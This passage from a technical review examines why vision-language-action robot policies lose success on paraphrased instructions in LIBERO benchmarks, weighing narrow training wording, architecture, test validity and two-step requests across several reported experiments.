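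When the request is longer, execution becomes the main problem. Arora and colleagues combined LIBERO-Goal tasks into 160 two-step requests, such as opening the middle drawer and then moving the wine bottle onto the rack. The encoder identified both steps in the right order in 138 of them, but the robot completed both in only 78. Wrong codes explain 18 of the 82 failures, although an observer who saw only the score might blame the unfamiliar sentence. In 20 episodes the robot had to open the drawer and then move an object. It opened the drawer every time, but in 18 episodes its arm pushed the drawer shut again on the way to the bowl or the bottle.

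### Does the same hold for ordinary VLAs?

CoBoVLA's clean separation is partly a result of its design. The later parts of the model receive the encoder's code but not the instruction itself. If the encoder produces the code for the plate when the person said "sideboard", success on the original task is nearly impossible, but if the code is right, odd wording can't affect the movement. In OpenVLA or π0.5, however, the words can influence every action, and a partly understood instruction may not select any single task.

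In one CoBoVLA experiment, Arora and colleagues trained a second planner that received the encoder's vectors without rounding them to the nearest codes. On a set of 200 paraphrases, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, against 77% for the planner with rounded codes. It was also worse on the standard instructions, with 82 successes in 100 episodes against 93. These results suggest that small inaccuracies in a sentence's vector can spoil a movement if they aren't rounded off, though each planner was trained only once. In an ordinary VLA, an unfamiliar word may therefore cause both misreading and bad execution.

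The proportions also differ between policies. CoBoVLA's encoder learned from thousands of paraphrases but still misread about 15% of the LIBERO-Para sentences. By the simple model above, π0.5 would have chosen the wrong task for about 27% of them (1 − 71.4 / 97.6 ≈ 0.27).

The kind of mistake does carry over to ordinary VLAs. In the target-replacement experiments, both in simulation and on real robots, they went to the wrong object and completed the familiar task. The scene outweighed the instruction in those cases, whereas in the sideboard example the instruction led to the wrong task, but the movements were competent in both. The evidence about ordinary VLAs is less direct for paraphrases on LIBERO-Goal, because it consists of paths that strayed from the usual one. Researchers could use the existing simulator to check, after each failure, whether the robot had achieved one of the other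 nine goals.

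## Is narrow wording the cause, and does more varied wording remove the effect?

A policy trained on one sentence per task has usually also been trained on few tasks and few demonstrations, and its robot training may have damaged the knowledge in its language model. Any of these could explain why it fails on paraphrases. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change only the wording of the training instructions. Li and colleagues did this with base OpenVLA, and the drop in performance on paraphrases almost disappeared.

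### The same demonstrations with different sentences

The experiment compared two copies of the released OpenVLA for LIBERO-Spatial, which had learned ten tasks from ten sentences. Both copies trained for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations with the same settings. For one copy, a random paraphrase from a pool of 210, or 21 per task, replaced the instruction in every training sample. The other copy kept the original instructions as a control, because longer training alone could improve the results.

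| Policy | Training instruction | Paraphrase from the pool | Withheld paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered success by 38.0 points before the further training. After the training, it lowered success by 32.0 points in the control and raised it by 2.0 points in the copy trained on paraphrases. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with another random seed, paraphrasing lowered success by 36.8 points in the control and by 2.0 points in the copy trained on paraphrases. The further training was short, using 16,000 samples at eight per step, less than a third of the number of time steps in the demonstrations.

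The paraphrases in the third column were part of the training pool, so a policy could have done well on them by memorising 210 sentences instead of ten. Memorisation is not the full explanation, because training on paraphrases also helped with the more conversational ones in the last column, which neither copy had trained on. These changed success by +2.0 points in the copy trained on paraphrases and by −26.4 points in the control. Typing errors, which were also absent from the training pool, lowered success by 6.8 points in the copy trained on paraphrases, compared with 28.8 points in the original policy.

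To check that the copy trained on paraphrases still used its instruction, Li and colleagues gave it the instructions for other tasks. It completed the original task in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 2.4% before the further training, so its language share was still 97%.

The same training on paraphrases also worked on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy can't succeed without the instruction. It cut the loss caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control lost 43.6. For OpenVLA-OFT, the loss on LIBERO-Goal fell from 10.4 points to zero, while the control lost 10.0. On paraphrases withheld from training, OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.0 points and its control lost 7.2. Further training lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on the training instructions by about 3 points with or without paraphrases, so the paraphrases weren't responsible.

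One check suggested that training on paraphrases may instead make a policy too tolerant of changes in wording. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in the tests described a different task. On the LIBERO-Spatial sentences among those 78, success fell by 40.2 points for the control but by only 1.9 points for the copy trained on paraphrases. If the judgements are right, that copy kept doing the original task when the sentence described a slightly different one. But the judgements may be too strict about phrases that give the bowl's location, and Li and colleagues leave the question open.

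For these two policies, narrow wording causes most of the performance loss from this kind of paraphrase. The result doesn't show that training on paraphrases taught them to combine the parts of a sentence, because all the tests used the same ten tasks per suite, and a policy could pass them just by matching many wordings to each task.

A less detailed experiment points the same way. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) trained a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, using 20 paraphrases for each of LIBERO's 40 standard instructions. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered success on the reworded instructions of LIBERO-Plus by 12.3 points, but didn't change success under the benchmark's six other kinds of change, which don't affect the language.

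### Could too few tasks or damaged pretraining explain it?

Training on more tasks barely reduced the effect in the LIBERO-Para tests of Kim and colleagues, which suggests that a general lack of variety is not the cause. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell about as much after training on all 40 standard tasks (32.4 points) as after training on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks (33.2). Renaming an object lowered success slightly more for the version trained on more tasks (51.0 points against 48.3).

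The 30 extra tasks add some variety in wording. They include "pick up", which does not appear in the LIBERO-Goal instructions, and descriptions such as "black bowl" and "wooden cabinet". But they always call a bowl a "bowl" and a cabinet a "cabinet", so the policy could not learn from them that "sideboard" is another word for "cabinet".

Freezing π0.5's vision-language model did not make the policy more robust to paraphrases. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fine-tuning on LIBERO damages the pretrained model's language knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained only 300 million of the frozen version's 3.3 billion parameters, yet its success rate fell by half on paraphrases, from 78.6% to 39.1%, while the ordinary version lost about a quarter of its success.

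This is good evidence that damage during LIBERO training isn't the main cause. It doesn't rule out damage from earlier robot training, because the frozen weights came from a version of π0.5 that had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The frozen policy was also less capable to begin with, so the two versions differ in more than their language knowledge.

Model size alone does not determine how well a policy handles paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT, the largest model in LIBERO-Para, does worse on paraphrases than two smaller ones, and Li and colleagues removed nearly all of base OpenVLA's performance loss without making the model larger.

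Watts and Cui compared tasks that π0.5 had trained on with LIBERO-90 tasks that it had not. Among pairs of phrasings that differ by a single edit, 44% had a statistically significant difference in success of at least 18 points on trained tasks, against 5% on untrained tasks. Needlessly complicated instructions lowered success from 97% to 47% on trained tasks but only from 52% to 48% on untrained ones.

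A general weakness in language should have appeared in both groups, so this comparison also suggests that the training is a cause. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the two groups contain different tasks. The policy may also depend less on the sentence when the task is unfamiliar, as Watts and Cui suggest. It still responded to the sentence, since the best phrasings they found raised success on the untrained tasks from 52% to 66%.

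### Why averaging over paraphrases fails

If unfamiliar wording only made a policy's actions noisier, several paraphrases together should work better than one. Language models often improve in this way when a program samples several answers to a question and keeps the most common. Li and colleagues explain why paraphrases are different. Let a* be a correct action, and write the policy's action under paraphrase k as a* + b_k + ε_k. Here b_k is the systematic error, or bias, that comes from the wording, and ε_k is random error that averages to zero. If the random errors are independent, the average action Ā over K paraphrases has the expected squared error

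E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

The second term, the variance, shrinks as K grows, but the first shrinks only if the biases cancel. For example, if three paraphrases send the gripper 4, 5 and 6 cm too far to the left, their average is still 5 cm too far left.

As in their test with three paraphrases, Li and colleagues usually executed the medoid, the action closest to the others, because averaging two good grasps from opposite sides could cause a collision. The formula describes averages, not medoids, but a medoid can be no better than the best action it is chosen from. The table gives results for base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, before any training on paraphrases.

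| Source of each action | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| The paraphrase with the most confident action, out of three | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Medoid of four random samples from the training instruction | 86.4% |

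Taking the medoid of four samples from one paraphrase can reduce only their random error, because all four share the same bias. Doing so raised success by 10.4 points, but success was still 27.6 points lower than with the training instruction. Most of the loss therefore comes from bias, and combining different paraphrases didn't cancel it either.

Using the medoid of the actions produced by the training instruction and three paraphrases lowered success by 16.8 points. The medoid came from a paraphrase at 72% of the steps, close to the 75% expected from a random choice among the four. When Li and colleagues instead selected the action in which the policy was most confident, it came from the training instruction only 37% of the time, which is hardly better. After training on paraphrases, using the medoid no longer lowered success, as one would expect if the further training had reduced the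 biases.

Rewriting the instruction before the policy receives it can work better, because this addresses the bias directly. Watts and Cui had a language model rewrite each instruction once, following 10 to 20 rules such as keeping "plate" instead of using "dish". They derived the rules by measuring how the policy performed with many phrasings. On LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had trained on, rewriting raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% without changing the policy.

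### Training on paraphrases is not always enough

Watts and Cui also studied a version of π0 whose developers had trained it on rephrased instructions. They estimate that this improved its success on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. But a single edit could still change success by as much as 61 percentage points, from 69% when the policy was told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" to 8% without the word "purple". Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

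Watts and Cui searched for large differences, so typical edits matter less than their examples. The examples are compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who averaged over many paraphrases and could have missed a few that still failed badly. A familiar sentence doesn't always work best. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time with "fire up the stove" and 6% with "turn on the stove", although the second is a LIBERO-Goal training instruction. Perhaps the familiar sentence triggered movements that suit the LIBERO-Goal scene but not this one.

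Varied wording does not seem to have been enough for SmolVLA. Arora and colleagues trained it for 3,000 more steps on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, with 80% of the instructions replaced by generated paraphrases. Success rose from 8% to 36.5% on a fixed set of 200 LIBERO-Para episodes, but fell from 83% to 67% over 100 episodes with the standard instructions. Longer training would probably not have helped, because the loss on both training and validation data stopped falling after about 2,000 steps.

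The improvement varied widely between tasks. SmolVLA now succeeded in 18 of 20 episodes with reworded instructions to turn on the stove, but in only 2 of 20 with reworded instructions to put the cream cheese in the bowl. On the standard instructions, 11 of the 16 lost successes came from the three tasks that involve putting the bowl on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. These tasks differ only in the destination, so the policy may have become worse at telling similar instructions apart, but each task had only ten episodes.

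The 36.5% doesn't contradict OpenVLA's nearly complete recovery, because about half of the LIBERO-Para sentences rename an object, while Li and colleagues kept the names. Arora and colleagues didn't train a control copy of SmolVLA for equally long on the original instructions, so some or all of the 16-point loss could come from the further training itself, as the loss on standard instructions did for OpenVLA-OFT.

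### Is the architecture to blame?

CoBoVLA, which gives the words only to a separate text encoder, scored 78.5% on the same 200 episodes. The encoder learned from the same collection of paraphrases, so CoBoVLA's 42-point advantage over SmolVLA may appear to come from separating language from control.

But the two models didn't learn from equal amounts of language. SmolVLA can learn from a sentence only if it is paired with a demonstration of its task, and the collection has only 105 to 117 paraphrases for each LIBERO-Goal instruction. CoBoVLA's separate encoder needs no demonstrations, so it could learn from all 27,222 paraphrases in the collection, most of them for instructions that no robot had carried out. The encoder was also trained to produce matching codes for paraphrases of the same instruction, and CoBoVLA's planner learned from additional simulated episodes. The comparison therefore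 doesn't show how much of the difference between the models came from the design and how much from the extra text.

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence about architecture because its training data contained no paraphrases. In VLA-Adapter, a Qwen language model processes the instruction and a camera image, and a separate action network produces the movements. Yin and Zhang gave the Qwen model the fixed sentence "perform the task" and sent the real instruction through T5, a frozen text encoder that doesn't receive the image. They trained the action network from scratch on the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions.

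| Policy | LIBERO-Para, usual design | LIBERO-Para, redesigned | Standard instructions, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 70.9% | 98.0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.5% | 49.1% | 78.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 91.0% |

The extra encoder alone doesn't explain the gain. When Yin and Zhang added T5 to VLA-Adapter but also left the instruction in its usual place, the policy succeeded only 47.3% of the time. Adding T5 to π0.5 as a supplement to the usual instruction made little difference. π0.5 still succeeded 74.0% of the time when T5 received another task's instruction, so it hardly used T5.

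They argue that the usual models retain the correct task internally, but that processing image and text together distorts how they pass it on. In one test, they ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase but replaced the language features entering its last action block with those from the training instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This locates the problem in those features, but it doesn't show that the model had retained the task when given the paraphrase, because the replacement features came from the correct instruction and would have supplied the task even if the original features had lost it.

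Yin and Zhang avoid this problem in another test. They used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifts the features, then removed those directions from the features of the two remaining tasks. Success on paraphrases rose from 55% to 90% across 20 episodes. Directions learned from other tasks can't provide information about which task the current sentence requests, so the features must often have contained that information already. In a separate comparison, removing 32 random directions did not bring the actions for paraphrases closer to those for the training instructions. The image also contributes to the distortion. When Qwen received a fixed dummy image while the action network kept the real view, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

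Yin and Zhang conclude that the root cause is architectural, but their results are compatible with narrow wording as a cause. Training on one sentence per task does not determine how a policy responds to other sentences, and the architecture affects that response. An encoder that gives paraphrases similar vectors can reduce the drop in performance on paraphrases, because the action network can treat them alike without having trained on them. Training on paraphrases can also reduce the drop, by teaching the network to produce the right actions despite differences between the vectors.

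Policies with redesigned architectures still lose between 15 and 29 points on LIBERO-Para. ParaVLA, which Yin and Zhang built around the same idea, loses 19.5 points, although they describe its robustness as near-perfect. CoBoVLA, which has a separate encoder and was also trained on paraphrases, has the smallest reported loss at 10.3 points.

### What remains confounded

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same model in both designs, with and without paraphrases in each. Three of these four results exist for SmolVLA.

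| SmolVLA's success on LIBERO-Para | Trained on original instructions | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Usual design | 4.5% to 8% | 36.5% |
| Instruction encoded separately | 49.1% | no result |

The figures come from two laboratories with different test conditions and training recipes, so the 12.6-point difference between 49.1% and 36.5% doesn't establish that the design matters more than the wording. The missing result would show whether the effects of the two changes add together or whether one change makes the other unnecessary.

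No matched experiment has tested renamed objects either, though they cause most of the loss in LIBERO-Para for the stronger policies. Kim and colleagues chose not to test training on paraphrases because sentences generated by a language model could overlap with those in their benchmark. Arora and colleagues removed 74 exact matches from their collection, but near-copies may have remained and helped both CoBoVLA and SmolVLA.

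Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their withheld sentences. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote both these and the training paraphrases, so the two sets may share patterns of phrasing that people don't use. They think requests written by people would better test both the loss and the remedy, but they haven't collected any.

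## What can a paraphrase test show, and what can it not?

A paraphrase test is fair only if its sentences describe the same task as the training instruction. If one describes a different task, a robot that follows it correctly counts as a failure. People checked the model-written sentences in both LIBERO-Para and the October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, with very different results.

### Do the test sentences ask for the same task?

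For LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues had fifteen people read 205 of the 4,092 sentences. The readers compared each sentence with its original instruction and judged whether both would lead to the same behaviour in the LIBERO-Goal scene. A majority said they would for 204 of the 205 pairs, and at least twelve of the fifteen said so for 183. One rejection in 205 is consistent with at most about 3% faulty sentences in the whole benchmark, far too few to explain losses of 23 points or more.

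But the readers saw the original instruction beside the paraphrase, while the robot receives only the paraphrase. Someone who has just read "wine bottle" knows what "vessel" means in the next column. The readers' agreement shows that a paraphrase can carry the original meaning, but a listener who hasn't seen the original might still not recover it.

Li and colleagues used a stricter criterion. One of them, without seeing the type of paraphrase or the suite, judged whether a robot that followed the training instruction exactly would also have followed the paraphrase exactly. This researcher rejected 78 of the 240 sentences without recording reasons, although all of them had passed a check by another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. In the test of typing errors, about a third of the episodes used a rejected sentence. Typing errors seldom change a task, so the judgments may be too strict, though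 some of those sentences also had other changes.

The losses remain when only the accepted sentences count. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points.

| Policy and suite | All paraphrases | Paraphrases judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Base OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | −38.0 | −35.7 |
| Base OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | −36.8 | −31.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | −10.4 | −8.6 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | −7.2 | −7.1 |

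For base OpenVLA, the label also didn't correlate with how much a sentence lowered success, so sentences whose meaning changed can't be the main reason for its drop in success.

On LIBERO-Goal, the rejected sentences lowered success more, by 55.8 points for base OpenVLA and 17.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. Li and colleagues conclude that the policies followed the changed meaning. That may be true, but the simulator checked only whether the robot completed the original task. A robot that failed because the wording was odder would have received the same score as one that carried out the changed instruction.

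### When is a hint a request?

Most of the 22 LIBERO-Para pairs on which fewer than twelve readers agreed turn a command into a suggestion, a statement or some other indirect form, such as "The stove is still off". Even a listener who recognises a hint as a request may not know which task is meant. Arora and colleagues list some hints that CoBoVLA took for another task, including two that a person could easily mistake in the same way. "The stove is still clear" is supposed to mean that the robot should put the bowl on the stove, but CoBoVLA's encoder produced the code for turning the stove on. It made the opposite mistake with "the food is ready to be cooked on the stove", which is supposed to mean "turn on the stove".

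Hints and questions such as "Is the stove heating up?" account for only a small part of the drop in success. They make up 757 of the 4,092 paraphrases. Weighting the average success for each type by its number of sentences gives about 61% for the whole benchmark and about 64% without those two types. Both are far below the 95.0% that the same policies average on the training instructions.

A policy can also learn to interpret most hints. CoBoVLA's training sentences included indirect requests, and its encoder produced the right code for 92.0% of the hints that kept the object's usual name. This is easier because only one of the ten possible tasks is to turn something on. LIBERO-Para has no sentences for which the right response is to do nothing or to ask what the speaker meant. A robot that turned on the stove whenever somebody remarked that it was off would therefore lose no points, although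 this would be a fault in a real kitchen.

### What people leave unsaid

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (October 2026), Xu and Wu showed 50 people videos of 15 manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. To analyse the 750 instructions, Xu and Wu broke each task into events, such as placing one mug in one bin, and each event into an action, an object and a destination.

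| Average over instructions | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in any form | 95% | 74% |
| Actions, objects and destinations named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separately described manipulations per event | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People described longer tasks without listing each step. To have four objects sorted by colour, they might ask for all the yellow things in one bin and all the blue things in the other, which combines four separate actions into two requests.

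Paraphrase tests tend to deliberately exclude sentences that leave out details. Li and colleagues instructed the language model that checked their paraphrases to reject any sentence that dropped an object, a colour or a location. This rule protects the comparison, because a sentence without the destination may no longer ask for the same task, but it also removes one of the main ways in which human requests differ from templates. Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, had already noted that people describe similar tasks in very different words, skip common-sense steps and mention things that don't matter. Their policy learned from a single description per task, and they dealt with the ambiguity by giving the robot a demonstration along with the sentence.

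Xu and Wu then measured how much omissions affect robot policies. They tested π0.5 on 120 tasks from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, and varied what information the instruction included. Each row of the next table is an average over all 120 tasks.

| What the instruction gives | Example | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
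| Descriptions in place of names | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| The result, without the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| The action, without the object or destination | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 26.9% |
| Only a wish | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The policy did fairly well when the scene contained the missing information and much less well when the instruction left the goal open. Some of the failures in the last row may be due to the scoring. If the score requires the banana to be in the bowl, a robot that cleared the table by putting the banana somewhere else would fail despite following the instruction.

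The robots in this experiment received sentences that a language model had written to fit each category, not the 750 human instructions. Those human instructions were also meant for another person, and people may be more explicit with a robot. Generated paraphrases can also be more indirect than real requests. Few people would ask a robot to open the drawer by saying "the storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut", a paraphrase from LIBERO-Para. A score on generated sentences could therefore be higher or lower than the score on real requests.

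Training data also use a narrow range of wording, both in simulated benchmarks and in real-robot datasets. Drawing on an earlier analysis of robot datasets, Xu and Wu describe the language in LIBERO and several large real-robot datasets as highly repetitive, and contrast it with the richer language of ALFRED.

### Thousands of sentences, ten tasks

Even if every test sentence is a perfect paraphrase, a policy could succeed on all of them while using each sentence as a task identifier. Each of the 4,092 sentences in LIBERO-Para asks for one of ten tasks, so a map k that gives each sentence the right number from 1 to 10, together with ten competent single-task policies, would get a perfect score. MINERVA did well on reworded instructions in this way, with researchers supplying the numbers. A paraphrase test can show whether a policy recognizes tasks beyond a narrow set of wordings, but not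 whether it does so by combining the parts of a sentence.

A very simple program can compare a request with the ten training instructions and give the policy the most similar one. Li and colleagues tested this selection method, treating two sentences as similar if they shared many strings of three consecutive characters. "Stove", for example, contains "sto", "tov" and "ove". The program chose the right instruction for 95.5% of their 1,398 paraphrases.

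| Kind of paraphrase | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewording | 85.7% | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Word substitution | 82.9% | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Restructured sentence | 75.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Typing errors and casing | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversational | 88.6% | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The method failed on about a quarter of the restructured LIBERO-Spatial sentences because the ten originals differ only in where the bowl is. Comparing sentence embeddings did worse, with 62.9% correct, even though the researchers had kept only paraphrases whose embeddings were close to those of their originals.

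Li and colleagues didn't run a robot with the matched instructions, but their other results allow an estimate. On LIBERO-Goal, base OpenVLA succeeds in 76.0% of episodes with the right training instruction and in none with a wrong one. With matching, it should succeed on about 0.986 × 76.0 ≈ 75% of generally reworded requests, compared with 39% when it receives the paraphrase itself. On restructured LIBERO-Spatial sentences, where it succeeds 85.6% of the time with the right instruction and 2.4% with a wrong one, the estimate is

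0.757 × 85.6 + 0.243 × 2.4 ≈ 65%

Without matching, it scored 38% on those sentences, and after training on paraphrases it scored about 79%. So a program that has no information about stoves or bowls could remove nearly all of the loss on LIBERO-Goal and more than half of the loss in the hardest case.

These paraphrases keep the objects' names, which makes them easy to match. "Switch on the hob" is harder. Based on counts of three-character strings, its cosine similarity is 0.40 to "turn on the stove" but 0.43 to "put the bowl on the stove", because the second contains "the" twice. The program would therefore match it to a bowl task. It would also match "turn off the stove" to "turn on the stove", with a similarity of 0.77. A paraphrase test can't reveal that second mistake because it includes no requests for tasks outside the list.

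Arora and colleagues acknowledge that matching each paraphrase to the closest training instruction and giving that instruction to a strong policy might work on LIBERO-Para, and that they haven't tried it. π0.5 succeeds in 97.6% of episodes on the training instructions, so a matching program paired with it would need to choose correctly for only about 83% of the paraphrases to equal CoBoVLA's 81.1%. A program that compares three-character strings may not be that accurate, since half the paraphrases rename an object, but a language model given the list of ten instructions might be.

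### Two known tasks in one sentence

A policy that only matches instructions to a list of known tasks is less likely to pass a test that requests two tasks in sequence, provided that the pair is absent from training. Arora and colleagues gave CoBoVLA 160 two-step requests, with ten episodes for each of 16 ordered pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks. For half the episodes, a language model fused the two requests into one sentence. For the rest, the researchers joined two LIBERO-Para paraphrases, sometimes mentioning the second task first, as in a request to put the serving bowl on the stove after opening the cupboard's middle compartment.

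CoBoVLA completed both tasks in 48.8% of the episodes. The next table assigns each failure to the first problem that applies.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Both tasks completed | 78 |
| Encoder misread the sentence | 18 |
| Robot didn't complete the first task | 11 |
| Robot moved on before completing the first task | 5 |
| Robot undid the first task during the second | 22 |
| Robot left the first task intact but failed the second | 26 |

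Most of the failures were control errors rather than language errors. When the encoder was right, the robot completed both tasks in 74 of 138 episodes, or 54%. If the misread requests were otherwise no harder than the rest, a perfect encoder would have raised the overall success rate by only about 5 points.

The control errors depend on how the first task changes the scene for the second. CoBoVLA put the bowl on the plate in seven of ten attempts but never went on to put the wine bottle on the rack. No demonstration of the rack task begins with the bowl on the plate. When the second task was to turn on the stove, CoBoVLA completed both tasks in at least eight of ten attempts for four of the five pairs.

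SmolVLA completed neither task in any of its 80 episodes, though a policy that recognizes tasks from varied wording should have completed at least one. Its failure may have had nothing to do with combining tasks, because it also fails on nearly all reworded single requests, and none of the two-task instructions simply joined two training instructions. Testing an instruction that does this, such as "turn on the stove, then put the bowl on the plate", would separate trouble with combining tasks from trouble with new wording.

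CoBoVLA also had help that SmolVLA lacked. Its encoder had trained on thousands of two-task sentences, though not on the test pairs in either order. A scripted movement returned the arm to its starting pose between tasks. The planner had learned to recognise when a task was finished by training on 80 recorded attempts at the 16 test pairs, begun from other starting states. Xu and Wu found that similar help makes a large difference to other policies. The success rate of π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when it was given fully specified steps one at a time instead of all at once. Returning the arm to its home position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by 11.8 points.

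Even with this help, CoBoVLA's result is evidence of combination, because the encoder had to split an unfamiliar request into two parts and put them in order. But each part is still one of ten whole tasks. The test doesn't include a new pairing of object and destination, such as the bowl on the rack, and CoBoVLA's codes suggest that such a pairing would be a problem. "Put the wine bottle on the rack" has the code 13 13 13 17 13 13, and "put the bowl on the plate" has 13 13 13 27 13 13. The codes differ only in the fourth number, so replacing the bottle's 17 with the bowl's 27 to request the bowl on the rack produces the code for putting the bowl on the plate.
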